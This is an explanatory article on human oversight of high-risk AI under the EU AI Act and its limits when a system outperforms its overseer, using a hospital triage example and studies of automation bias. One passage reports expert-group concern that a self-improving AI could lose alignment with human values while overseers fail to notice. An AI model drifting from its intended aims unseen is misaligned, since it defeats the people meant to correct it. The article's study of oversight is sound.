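# Human oversight requirements and their limits for superhuman AI systems

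## What do "human oversight" and "superhuman" mean?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person monitors an AI system in use and has the ability and authority to correct or stop it. Researchers studied much the same kind of oversight in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production for decades before legislators wrote it into AI law. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act now requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, which the Act subjects to special duties because of their intended purpose or their role in a regulated product. This requirement clearly makes sense while the overseer can recognise the system's mistakes. It is much less clear what oversight can achieve once the system is better at the task than the overseer, which may already be the case for a few narrow tasks.

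One example is an emergency department that uses an AI system for triage, the sorting of patients by how soon they need care. Front desk staff enter each patient's complaint, age and vital signs, and the system marks the patient urgent or not urgent. Urgent patients see a doctor at once, and the others wait. The system can err by marking someone with a heart attack not urgent or someone with a sprained ankle urgent. Under the Act, the company that develops the system and places it on the market is the provider, and the hospital that uses it under its own authority is the deployer. In most of what follows, the overseer is a triage nurse.

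### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The way the hospital has arranged the work determines what the nurse can do about a wrong mark. European policy took its names for the possible arrangements from *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that advised the European Commission.

With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect without a human contribution. The system proposes "not urgent", and the patient's place in the queue stays open until the nurse confirms. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and can intervene. For example, the triage system reorders the queue, and the nurse can move a patient up. The Guidelines also use this term for intervention during the system's design. Human-in-command is the Guidelines' term for the power to decide whether, when and how to use a system. A medical director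 who switches the triage system off at night is using that power, and can do so without looking at any patient's record.

Each arrangement has drawbacks. In *Let Me Take Over*, Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues (2021) point out that requiring a human contribution at every step creates bottlenecks, and that the person may lack the information to contribute anything useful. A supervisor on the loop has to keep up with both the system and its surroundings, and does harm by trusting the system too much or too little. They conclude that a human presence does not by itself amount to control.

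"In the loop" and "on the loop" are also rather poor guides to who is responsible for what. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) replaces the spatial distinction with a causal test based on what would have happened if the person had done nothing. If no decision would have been made, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the decision would have taken effect anyway, but the person could have prevented or changed it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch.

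The test separates arrangements that look almost the same on a screen. In one hospital, the nurse must press "accept" before a mark counts. In another, it counts unless she objects within sixty seconds. Baum and Laux consider this a difference in kind, whereas an older and influential scale of automation places approval and a timed veto one step apart, treating the veto as giving the computer only a little more authority. If the nurse is busy with a patient who has collapsed, unreviewed marks wait in the first hospital but go through in the second.

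A nurse who presses "accept" two hundred times a shift without reading is in the loop, because nothing happens without her approval, but she is not overseeing the system. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared and who is in a position to monitor the system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They place the overseer's role on the loop, whereas the Guidelines treat having a human in the loop as one way of achieving oversight. This disagreement matters less in practice because Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both roles. However, they warn that someone who helps to run a process tends to lose the distance needed to criticise it, and suggest that a second person, less involved in the daily work, should then review the pattern of decisions.

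Switches also differ in timing. The nurse at the screen can change a mark before it affects the patient. A manager who reads last week's marks on Monday can have the system adjusted, but too late for last week's patients. The hospital can also act before any patient arrives, for instance by requiring that a nurse see everyone with chest pain, whatever the system's mark. This is anticipatory oversight, which means setting and revising the rules, limits and escalation conditions under which a system acts. According to Baum and Laux, it differs from ordinary design because people fit the rules to a particular place of use and keep revising them based on how the system behaves there.

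The dispute about superhuman systems mostly concerns direct human oversight, in which a person judges the system's outputs or actions using their own knowledge, without help from other AI systems. This boundary is not firm, because working with an AI system can shape what a person knows. Baum and Laux describe an intensive care clinician who has worked with an early-warning system for so long that her sense of which patients are in danger now follows its predictions. Even when she overrules the system, she relies on judgement it helped to form.

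### A safeguard and a training signal

European regulators and researchers on trustworthy AI treat oversight as a safeguard for systems in use, which will sometimes fail and need a person there to limit the damage. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) write in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that people in many fields increasingly regard oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that overseers miss errors and add new ones, and that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so.

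Another group approaches oversight through alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. If a hospital wanted a triage system to find the sickest patients, but the system had learned to copy past nurses, including their mistakes, it would be misaligned.

For alignment researchers, human judgement also helps to create the system. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human evaluators rate highly. Typically, the evaluators compare sample outputs, and developers train a second model to predict their preferences. The developers then adjust the original model towards outputs with high predicted ratings.

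An overseer's mistake therefore has different consequences in the two settings. If the nurse accepts a wrong mark, one patient waits too long, but if evaluators consistently prefer convincing wrong answers to correct ones, training makes convincing wrong answers more common. This is one reason alignment researchers worry about what evaluators cannot see.

### Superhuman at what, and compared with whom?

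A system is superhuman at a task when it outperforms the best available human overseer at that task, even if it does so at no other task. A pocket calculator, for example, is superhuman at long division. The definition does not imply that the system has general intelligence, let alone intentions.

It also makes the label depend on who is available. A triage system might perform worse than a senior emergency physician in a teaching hospital but better than the one newly qualified nurse on duty at night in a small department. The same software would then count as superhuman only in the small department.

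The competence gap is the difference in ability between a system and its overseer on a given task. Suppose the system's marks are right more often than the nurse's. There are only two possible marks, so when they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and over many patients it will more often be the system. She may recognize some exceptions from her own knowledge, but she can no longer conclude from disagreement alone that she has found an error.

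Speed and volume are a separate difficulty. A nurse may judge patients far better than the system does and still be unable to check it effectively if it marks patients for twelve hospitals at once. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes by itself in an emergency. The driver may know that the car should brake, but the braking is over before a person could step in. Someone can, however, adjust the sensitivity of the brakes beforehand. Extra reviewers or a slower system can also help with problems of speed and volume.

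Some systems reach their outputs for reasons nobody can follow. If the system outputs only "not urgent", the nurse has no reasoning to check. She can still examine the patient and, if she is the better judge, overrule the system based on what she finds. But this takes longer than it would with an explanation, and she will probably miss some errors that an explanation would have exposed.

These problems often occur together, so it is easy to present a remedy for one as a remedy for another. If a triage system explains its reasoning in full and then waits an hour for the nurse's answer, speed and opacity are no longer problems, but she will still miss a flaw in the reasoning if she lacks the knowledge to spot it. Gaube and colleagues treat error detection as dependent on both the overseer's capability and how detectable the errors are. Baum and Laux cite speed, opacity and scale to explain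 why reviewing an autonomous system's actions may not be enough. They do not list the gap in competence, which is the one that most troubles alignment researchers.

### What systems could do in 2026

The emergency department is a good place to look for a competence gap because researchers have tested large language models (systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text) against doctors there. In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) used the records of real patients at a Boston hospital from three points in their care: triage, the first examination by a doctor, and admission. OpenAI's model o1 and two attending physicians each listed the likely diagnoses. Two other physicians scored the lists without knowing which came from the model.

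When *Science* published the study on 30 April 2026, its title no longer contained the word "superhuman". At triage, o1 identified the correct diagnosis in 67% of 76 cases, compared with 55% and 50% for the two physicians, as Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. o1's lead over the better physician amounts to about nine patients. In the 2024 preprint, which used 79 cases, that lead was 11 percentage points at triage and shrank to 4 by admission, when o1 and the physicians had more information.

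So o1 did better than two particular doctors at naming a diagnosis from the written records of real cases, and newer models have since replaced it. But o1 was not asked to triage patients by deciding who should wait, and Brodeur and colleagues themselves observe that emergency decisions often depend more on triage and immediate management than on diagnostic accuracy. The part of their study closest to the nurse's question used invented teaching cases and measured how many of the diagnoses that a clinician must not miss appeared on each list at triage. On that measure, an earlier version, o1-preview, had no statistically significant lead over the physicians. Xing also complained that the study didn't analyze where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, for instance, and readers couldn't tell from the average.

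At triage itself, however, models tested in 2026 did much worse than clinicians. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence in Sequential Clinical Triage* (Srirag, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient. Each model could assign one of five levels of urgency at once or wait to read more. The study measured agreement with the correct level on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is what chance would produce, and large disagreements count more than small ones. The best model scored 0.295, while three experienced clinicians scored between 0.887 and 0.943 on the same 50 conversations.

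The models failed because their answers depended almost entirely on the opening exchange, in which the patient states the main complaint. When Srirag and colleagues deleted later parts of the conversation, the scores barely changed. The models could identify the warning signs in those parts when asked, yet the probability of the correct level fell as the conversation went on in the four models where the researchers could measure it. Turning on extended reasoning mostly made the results worse. But when the same models received a completed patient record instead of a conversation, agreement rose to between 0.592 and 0.701.

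That last figure helps to reconcile the two studies. In both, the models did best where clinicians had already asked the questions and written down the answers. In Narang (2026), *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, Adam Rodman, a senior author on the Boston study, similarly says that the models are very good with information that a physician has curated but poor at much of the work of gathering it. A system can thus outperform its overseer at one step of a job and still depend on that person for the previous step.

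Results also vary widely between products and sets of questions. ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that OpenAI launched in January 2026, rated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were, according to the abstract of *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. That test used 60 cases written by clinicians, each under 16 conditions. ChatGPT-5.5 made the same kind of error in 4 of 50 high-risk cases in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which covered only respiratory questions. Judging whether either system is superhuman would also require clinicians' error rates on the same cases.

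Even a direct comparison with clinicians can fail to show that an AI system is better. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* tested seven models on 39,375 real cases from a hospital in Thessaloniki, and the best matched the physicians' urgency level 61.7% of the time. The study treated the physicians' decisions as correct, so no model could outscore them, and one that spotted an emergency they had missed would have been marked wrong.

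## What do the EU guidelines and Article 14 require?

The European rules on oversight predate most of these tests. The High-Level Expert Group finished its guidelines in 2019, and the AI Act, which made some of the same ideas law, entered into force on 1 August 2024. Under both, a person should be able to step in when a system goes wrong. The non-binding guidelines also include a rule for cases where that person can do little to intervene, but Article 14 of the Act does not.

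### What the expert group wrote, and what it dropped

The High-Level Expert Group on AI drew up seven requirements for trustworthy AI, one of which is "human agency and oversight". It named the human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to achieve this, but did not ask for a human in the loop everywhere. A human in the loop can intervene in every decision cycle of the system, which the group said is in many cases "neither possible nor desirable".

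For example, the nurse could not keep up with the system that serves twelve hospitals. Even in one quiet department, each confirmation takes her away from a patient, and on an ordinary night nearly all of them will change nothing.

The group added that, all else being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more testing it needs and the stricter its governance should be. Testing can therefore make up for some missing oversight. A hospital that cannot have a nurse check each mark might run the system silently alongside its existing procedure for three months, compare the marks with the patients' eventual diagnoses, and only then let the system reorder the queue.

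The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, released for consultation on 18 December 2018, based the amount of testing on how much autonomy a system had. The final version bases it on how much oversight a person can exercise, which matters for systems that only give advice. A triage system has very little autonomy if the nurse must confirm every mark it makes. But if she cannot tell its good marks from its bad ones, she also exercises very little oversight, which under the final wording is a reason to test the system more. The group may not have had superhuman systems in mind when it changed the wording, but the final rule fits them better.

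The draft also called for AI systems to continue to behave as intended "when feedback signals become sparser", which is close to a concern of alignment research. It also called for people who use AI at work to be free to deviate from the system's recommendations, an idea that reappears in Article 14.

The group's 52 members disagreed about a section on "potential longer-term concerns", which opened with a notice that it had been "highly controversial" among them and that they had not settled how worrying its contents were. The section covered artificial consciousness, artificial moral agents and unsupervised, self-improving artificial general intelligence (AI that is not confined to one domain). A footnote explained that a self-improving system might build a more powerful successor, which might build another, and that this process could lose alignment with human values even if the original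 designers had carefully built those values in. The members stressed that this did not apply to the AI of 2018. They thought such scenarios might be very improbable but in some instances extremely harmful, so they recommended investing in reducing the uncertainty.

The nurse lacks the knowledge to check a mark, whereas the footnote concerns a system whose aims have changed. The two problems make each other worse, because someone who cannot judge a system's work will also struggle to notice that its aims have drifted.

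The draft drew more than 500 comments. The group delivered a revised text in March 2019, according to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), and presented it publicly on 8 April. The final Guidelines kept a shorter passage on longer-term concerns and still called for regular assessment of them, but dropped the account of how a self-improving system might lose alignment. A footnote replaced it, listing artificial general intelligence and superintelligence among some people's concerns and adding that many others consider them unrealistic. The group did not connect any of this to its requirement for human oversight.

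### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and legislators amended it in 2026 through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The amendments moved the dates for high-risk systems but did not change the wording of Article 14, which covers human oversight. The Commission's *Article 14* page reproduces the law as it stood on 27 July 2026.

Article 14(1) requires high-risk systems to be designed and developed so that "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies, can effectively oversee them while they are in use. A second AI system therefore cannot be the overseer, but a provider may give the human overseer software to work with. The same sentence mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools".

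Article 14 does not define "effectively". On one reading, oversight is effective if the overseer has the five abilities listed in Article 14(4), which a provider can demonstrate with design documents and a training manual. Another reading starts from the purpose of oversight in Article 14(2), which is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. On that reading, oversight that does not reduce these risks is not effective, even if the provider has good documentation.

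Article 14(2) covers reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as normal use. Suppose the provider intended the triage marks only to order the queue, but busy front desk staff begin sending home everyone the system marks not urgent. If the provider could have foreseen this, the oversight measures should address it.

Legislators added that oversight matters in particular where risks persist despite the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems, such as those on risk management and data. A provider therefore cannot skip testing on elderly patients and rely on the nurse to catch the mistakes. But the errors left for her are also the ones that everyone else failed to prevent. She will still catch some of them easily, because she can see that a patient is grey and sweating and the system cannot, but others will be errors that nobody knew how to find.

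Article 14(3) requires oversight to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". A system that sends patients home needs closer oversight than one that sorts sprained ankles into a queue. A system that reorders the queue by itself needs closer oversight than one that waits for confirmation. Context could include whether a senior physician is nearby or asleep at home.

The expert group's Guidelines call for more testing when people can hardly oversee a system, whereas Article 14(3) requires more oversight for systems that are riskier or more autonomous. A company can easily follow both rules for most products. But if a system is both dangerous and hard to check, Article 14 requires more oversight when people are least able to provide it. Other parts of the Act separately require testing, but nothing in Article 14 lets a provider make up for weak oversight by testing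 more.

Under the same paragraph, a provider may use either or both of two types of oversight measures. The provider builds the first type into the system before selling it, "when technically feasible". For example, a screen could highlight every patient whose vital signs conflict with the mark. The provider identifies the second type for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that a nurse must take a second blood pressure reading from anyone over 75 before accepting "not urgent".

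The phrase "when technically feasible" applies only to the built-in measures and does not appear in Article 14(1), which sets out the general duty. On a plain reading, a provider that finds a built-in safeguard impossible must still make effective oversight possible, so it has to look for something the hospital can do instead. Article 14 does not specify what follows if the hospital cannot do anything useful either.

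### The five abilities in Article 14(4)

Article 14(4), the most concrete part of the article, requires the provider to supply the system in a way that enables the people assigned to oversee it to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". This qualifier lets the abilities vary with the job. The nurse who decides about individual patients needs a quick way to change a mark, while a technician who watches the software may need a way to stop it. The text doesn't require each overseer to have all five abilities, so a hospital can probably divide them among several people, but then the person who notices a fault may not be allowed to act on it.

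Point (a) requires that overseers be able to understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. For the triage nurse, this might mean knowing that the provider tested the system mainly on adults, or seeing on a screen that it has marked 4% of patients urgent today, when the usual figure is 15%. She can notice such a drop without being a better judge of patients than the system. However, this kind of monitoring only detects changes. If the system has been missing the same kind of heart attack ever since the hospital installed it, today's figures will look normal.

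Point (b) requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system's output more than its reliability warrants. This applies particularly to systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. For example, if a triage system proposes marks to a nurse, the provider could warn her about the bias in training, or could have the screen ask for her own judgement before it shows the system's. Either might satisfy point (b), since it does not require overseers to be free of the bias.

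Point (c) requires that overseers can correctly interpret the output, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available. "Not urgent" might mean that the patient can safely wait four hours, or only that others should go first. If the system shows a score of 0.3, the nurse needs to know whether three in ten patients with that score turned out to need immediate care. The nurse can understand exactly what the system predicts about a patient with stomach pain and still not know whether the prediction is right.

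Point (d) gives overseers the power to decide, in any particular situation, not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. In an emergency department, the nurse might decide not to use the system for a patient who cannot describe his symptoms to the front desk, and assess him herself. She disregards a mark if she reads it and then acts on her own view, and overrides it if she changes "not urgent" to "urgent" in the queue. She reverses a mark by undoing something that has already happened, perhaps by calling back a patient who has been waiting for an hour, though this only helps if the delay has not already harmed him.

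Point (d) does not specify when she should use this power. It protects her equally whether she corrects the system's mistake or replaces a correct mark with a wrong one.

Finally, point (e) requires that overseers can intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it halts "in a safe state". When someone stops a triage system, there may be thirty people in the waiting room whose order depends on it. A safe state could be one in which the queue freezes, every unreviewed patient goes onto a list for the nurses, and nobody disappears from the screen. Stopping safely also requires enough nurses to take over, which no software design can provide. If the hospital has halved its triage staff since it bought the system, pressing the button may be more dangerous than leaving the system on.

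Of the five abilities, stopping the system requires the least medical knowledge. A manager can do it without being able to assess a patient. But she still needs a reason to stop it, and for that she depends on the monitoring in point (a) or on someone else's judgement.

### Two people for biometric identification

Article 14(5) adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which means identifying people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces on camera with a database. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

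This is the only case in which Article 14 itself requires a human in the loop. In other cases, a provider and deployer can put the human on the loop instead, as long as the oversight is commensurate with the risk.

As an invented example of what the second person adds, suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and correctly confirms 90% of true ones. If their mistakes are independent, both will confirm the same false match only 4% of the time. But both will confirm only 81% of true matches, so the police or a security firm will lose more of those than with one reviewer.

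The gain depends on the reviewers checking "separately". A second reviewer who sees that a colleague has already pressed "confirm" is likely to agree, and then the 4% figure no longer holds. Separation also doesn't help much if both reviewers fail for the same reason. For example, two strangers may look so alike in a blurred image that hardly anyone can tell them apart, so a second reviewer adds little. A second nurse would also add little if both nurses lacked the knowledge to see why a triage mark is wrong.

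The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where the requirement would be disproportionate under EU or national law. Wrong identifications in these fields can have very serious consequences, so this exception may remove the second reviewer where people would most want one.

### Able to oversee, but how well?

Article 14 is worded cautiously. Oversight "shall aim" to reduce risks, people must be able to oversee the system, and the provider must enable them to do the five things on the list. The article does not specify how often the people overseeing the system must succeed.

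Success could be measured by the hit rate, the share of the system's wrong outputs that the overseer overturns, and the false-alarm rate, the share of its right outputs that the overseer overturns. Imagine two hospitals that use the same triage software, with the same screens and training. In each, the system marks 100 patients wrongly in a month. The nurses in one hospital overturn 80 of the wrong marks, a hit rate of 80%, while those in the other overturn five, a hit rate of 5%. Under the list in Article 14(4), the provider has enabled both groups of nurses in the same way.

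There are decent reasons for Article 14 not to specify a hit rate. It covers systems used in schools, hospitals and courts and at borders, and no single rate would make sense for all of them. A hospital also can't calculate the rate until it knows which marks were wrong, and it may find out only days later, or never if the patient goes home and doesn't come back.

Results are still legally relevant. A supervisory authority that saw a hit rate of 5% could argue that nobody can "effectively" oversee the system, whatever controls it has. The provider would reply that the other hospital manages 80% with the same product, so the fault lies with the staff or how the hospital organises their work. Article 14 alone cannot resolve this argument, because it is mainly about the product, and Article 26 deals with the people.

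### The hospital's duty to choose its overseers

According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must take measures to ensure they use the system in line with its instructions. They must also assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

For the triage system, competence means being able to assess a patient, so the job could not go to front desk staff who lack that skill. Training would have to cover how this particular system tends to fail, which a nursing qualification does not teach. Authority means that the nurse can change a mark without first getting a doctor's approval, and arguably also that her manager does not count each change against her. Support might be as simple as a second nurse on the shift, so that she has time to look at the patients whose marks she is reviewing.

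Under *Article 26*, deployers also remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated, so a hospital sets its own staff rota. But if the provider states in its instructions for use that one nurse should review no more than thirty marks an hour, a hospital that gives her ninety is not following them. Much of the practical content of oversight may end up in these instructions, and the provider, which writes them, has some commercial reason to keep them undemanding.

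Legislators did not specify what the nurse must be competent to do. It may be enough that she can use the five abilities in Article 14(4), or she may also have to be able to tell when the system is wrong. The newly qualified nurse on night duty in a small department could meet only the first requirement, since she knows how to change a mark but not which marks to change. If the law requires the second and the system outperforms every available nurse, the hospital may have nobody to assign.

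### Adding a person does not change a system's legal class

These duties apply only to high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. The first is AI that is a regulated product covered by Annex I of the Act, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The second is AI with a use listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services, unless the system poses no significant risk of harm.

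RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems* notes that the Commission's draft guidance on Annex III discusses emergency patient triage. According to Osborne Clarke's *EU draft guidelines sharpen high-risk AI classification for medtech and digital health* (2026), triage tools that qualify as medical devices must comply with both the EU's medical device rules and the AI Act.

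Under the draft classification guidelines the Commission published on 19 May 2026, a company cannot avoid the high-risk classification by putting a nurse in charge and describing the software as advice. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* summarises the guidelines as saying that human involvement cannot change a system's intended purpose or area of use, so it does not affect whether the system is high-risk. The Act requires human oversight once a system is classified as high-risk.

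A rule that took AI systems out of the high-risk class whenever a human was present would undermine human oversight. Article 14 would no longer apply to a triage system used with a nurse present, so the provider would have no duty under that article to give her a usable override or the other abilities she needs to oversee the system effectively.

Whether a system is classified as high-risk depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treats high-risk uses as part of a general-purpose system's intended purpose if the provider presents the system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude those uses. Forbidding a use in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes it.

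A hospital can also become a provider without developing anything, if it changes the intended purpose of a general-purpose system that was not classified as high-risk so that it becomes high-risk, as Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) also points out. For example, if a department sets up an ordinary chatbot to sort its patients, the hospital itself may have to meet Article 14's design duties for a product whose inner workings it did not build and may not be able to alter.

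Mondaq reports that the draft guidelines treat several AI systems as one if their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, and that this also applies to AI agents coordinating linked actions. A provider could not, for instance, have one program summarise a patient's complaint and another rank the summaries, and then claim that neither performs triage.

The draft is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission first invited comments until 23 June, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* page later gave 23 July as the closing date and still described the guidelines as a draft in September 2026. The Commission also plans separate guidelines on how to comply with the high-risk requirements, and these guidelines should matter more for the meaning of "effectively".

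### When the duties begin

No hospital has to comply with Article 14 yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has updated since the Omnibus, confirms both new dates. If a triage system falls under both annexes, its provider would be wise to prepare for the earlier date.

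Older systems may be exempt for longer. Under the Act's transitional rules, the high-risk duties apply to systems already on the market before a cut-off date only if their design later changes significantly. The Commission's draft guidelines put the cut-off at 2 August 2026, but they predate the final adoption of the Omnibus. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private hospital could therefore keep an old triage system for years without Article 14 applying to it, provided that nobody significantly redesigns the software. A system built on a language model is less likely to stay exempt, because the model's developer may replace it every few months.

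### The technical standard that is still missing

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write them by April 2025. They missed that deadline and the next one, in August 2025. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one that the EU has published in its Official Journal, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's briefing lists only one finished standard as of October 2026, on quality management.

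The draft standard covering human oversight used to be prEN 18229-1, where "pr" marks a European standard that is not yet final. An early catalogue entry from ISS, the Serbian standards institute, describes it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together. In February 2026, *Human oversight for high‑risk AI systems* (2026), an article from VDE, the German electrical engineering association, still told providers to expect their oversight methods from that document.

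The standards bodies have since split the AI trustworthiness framework into parts. According to ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), Part 1 covers only logging, and its public enquiry ran from 28 May to 27 July 2026. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists transparency as Part 2. A separate draft, prEN 18229-3, now covers human oversight. DIN, the German standards institute, published it on 7 August 2026 and says the public comment period runs until 7 October 2026.

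Judging by its table of contents, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) turns Article 14 into engineering tasks. It sorts oversight into retrospective review, intervention triggered by an alert, and continuous monitoring. Examples would be, respectively, a manager who reads last week's triage marks, a nurse whom the system alerts to an unusual patient, and a nurse who watches the whole queue. Separate clauses cover how to disregard, override and reverse an output, how to bring a system to a safe state, and the time within which a person must react.

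The drafters also included clauses on overload and on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". They evidently expect that intervention will sometimes be impractical, because a system acts too fast or for other technical reasons. However, none of the headings refers to an overseer who has plenty of time and a working override but is a worse judge than the system.

BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, the British listing of the same draft, states that it is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. It is therefore aimed more at the company that sells the triage system than at a hospital deciding which nurse to assign. But it does cover training material, as well as measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with a clause on limits to the remaining risk in such cases.

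The draft standard appears to go further than the law on automation bias. It has one clause on awareness, which Article 14(4) mentions, and another on testing. A test could measure how often people accept the system's wrong outputs when using the actual screen. If the final standard sets a pass mark for that test, providers who want the presumption of conformity will have to meet a measured level of human performance, which Article 14 does not specify.

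## How well do people oversee AI systems today?

Researchers have measured how often people accept wrong AI outputs, mostly in experiments with doctors. They typically show the doctors AI advice, some of it deliberately wrong, and count how often the doctors follow the wrong advice. The doctors usually know enough to judge the cases themselves, but many still follow it.

### How automation bias works

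People who rely too much on a system make errors of commission when they follow a wrong output, and errors of omission when they miss something because the system did not point it out. The nurse makes an error of commission if the triage system marks a sprained ankle urgent and she sends the patient straight to a doctor. She makes an error of omission if she doesn't look into a patient's slurred speech because the screen shows no warning. Errors of omission are harder to find afterwards because the nurse took no action that anyone could question.

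Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, note that psychologists mainly explain automation bias by where people direct their attention. They cite work including Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, and list factors such as tiredness, workload, training, task difficulty and screen design. For example, a nurse with four people at her desk has good reason to attend to them rather than check an automated mark that is nearly always right.

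Attention also fades when nothing goes wrong. *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes this decline as well documented. One of its examples is the Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and take over if needed, was watching a television show on her phone.

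A more reliable system is therefore harder to monitor. Suppose the nurse needs two minutes to check a triage mark properly. If one mark in ten is wrong, she finds an error every 20 minutes on average. If the provider improves the system until only one mark in 500 is wrong, she finds one every 17 hours or so. She would have to be unusually conscientious to keep checking properly, and her manager might reasonably give her other work.

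The better system can still be much safer for patients. Among 10,000 patients, the old system makes 1,000 errors, and an alert nurse who catches 80% of them leaves 200 uncorrected. The new system makes 20 errors, and even if the nurse's catch rate drops to 5%, only 19 remain. But almost all of that improvement comes from the software, and the nurse now corrects one error instead of 800.

Lisanne Bainbridge described a related problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial control rooms. A company automates a job because the machine does it better than the operator, and then asks the operator to check the machine's work. In a passage that the EDPS quotes, she concluded that the operator can only judge whether the computer's decisions seem acceptable in general, and that "the human monitor has been given an impossible task." She also argued that operators lose skills they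 no longer practise, but need those skills most when something unusual happens and they must take over.

### What happens when the advice is wrong

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known recent experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms, each shown with a suggested category on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists believed that a new AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had chosen them. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

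*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports how accurately radiologists with different levels of experience chose a category when an AI suggested one. When the suggestion was correct, all three experience groups chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, 24.8% among moderately experienced ones and 45.5% among very experienced ones.

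These figures probably don't carry over directly to hospitals, because the radiologists were responding to a simulated product in an experiment and no patient depended on their answers. Diagnostic Imaging, a trade publication, reports that the researchers did not test how well the radiologists read mammograms without AI, so some of the mistakes may not be due to the suggestions. Still, the gap is very large, and the radiologists could have noticed that almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong.

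*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that did include readings without AI. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans twice, once with AI and once without. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in a blood vessel) that was not there. Inexperienced readers rated these scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Experience seems to protect readers from being misled by the AI, but there were too few readings to show that experts are immune, and the experts in the mammography experiment were not.

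Both studies measured how people respond to false suggestions from a system. Another mammography experiment tested omissions by having the AI miss cancers. The radiologists' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, dropped from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers also tracked eye movements and found that the radiologists looked less at these cases, which fits the explanation that they paid less attention to the cancers rather than considering and dismissing them.

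All of these systems analysed images. Language models might cause stronger automation bias because their writing is fluent and sounds confident. *Augmentation or erosion?* considers this plausible, but none of the studies it identified tested it directly. A triage chatbot that wrote a paragraph on why a patient could wait might persuade the nurse more than a coloured mark would, but it might also give her something specific to disagree with.

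### Rejecting good advice

People can also trust AI systems too little. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (2024), a statement by five radiology societies, warns of "algorithmic aversion" as well as automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier describe this aversion as a tendency to trust an algorithm's opinion less than a human's, even when the algorithm has proved more accurate. A nurse who has seen the triage system miss one heart attack may keep changing its correct marks for weeks.

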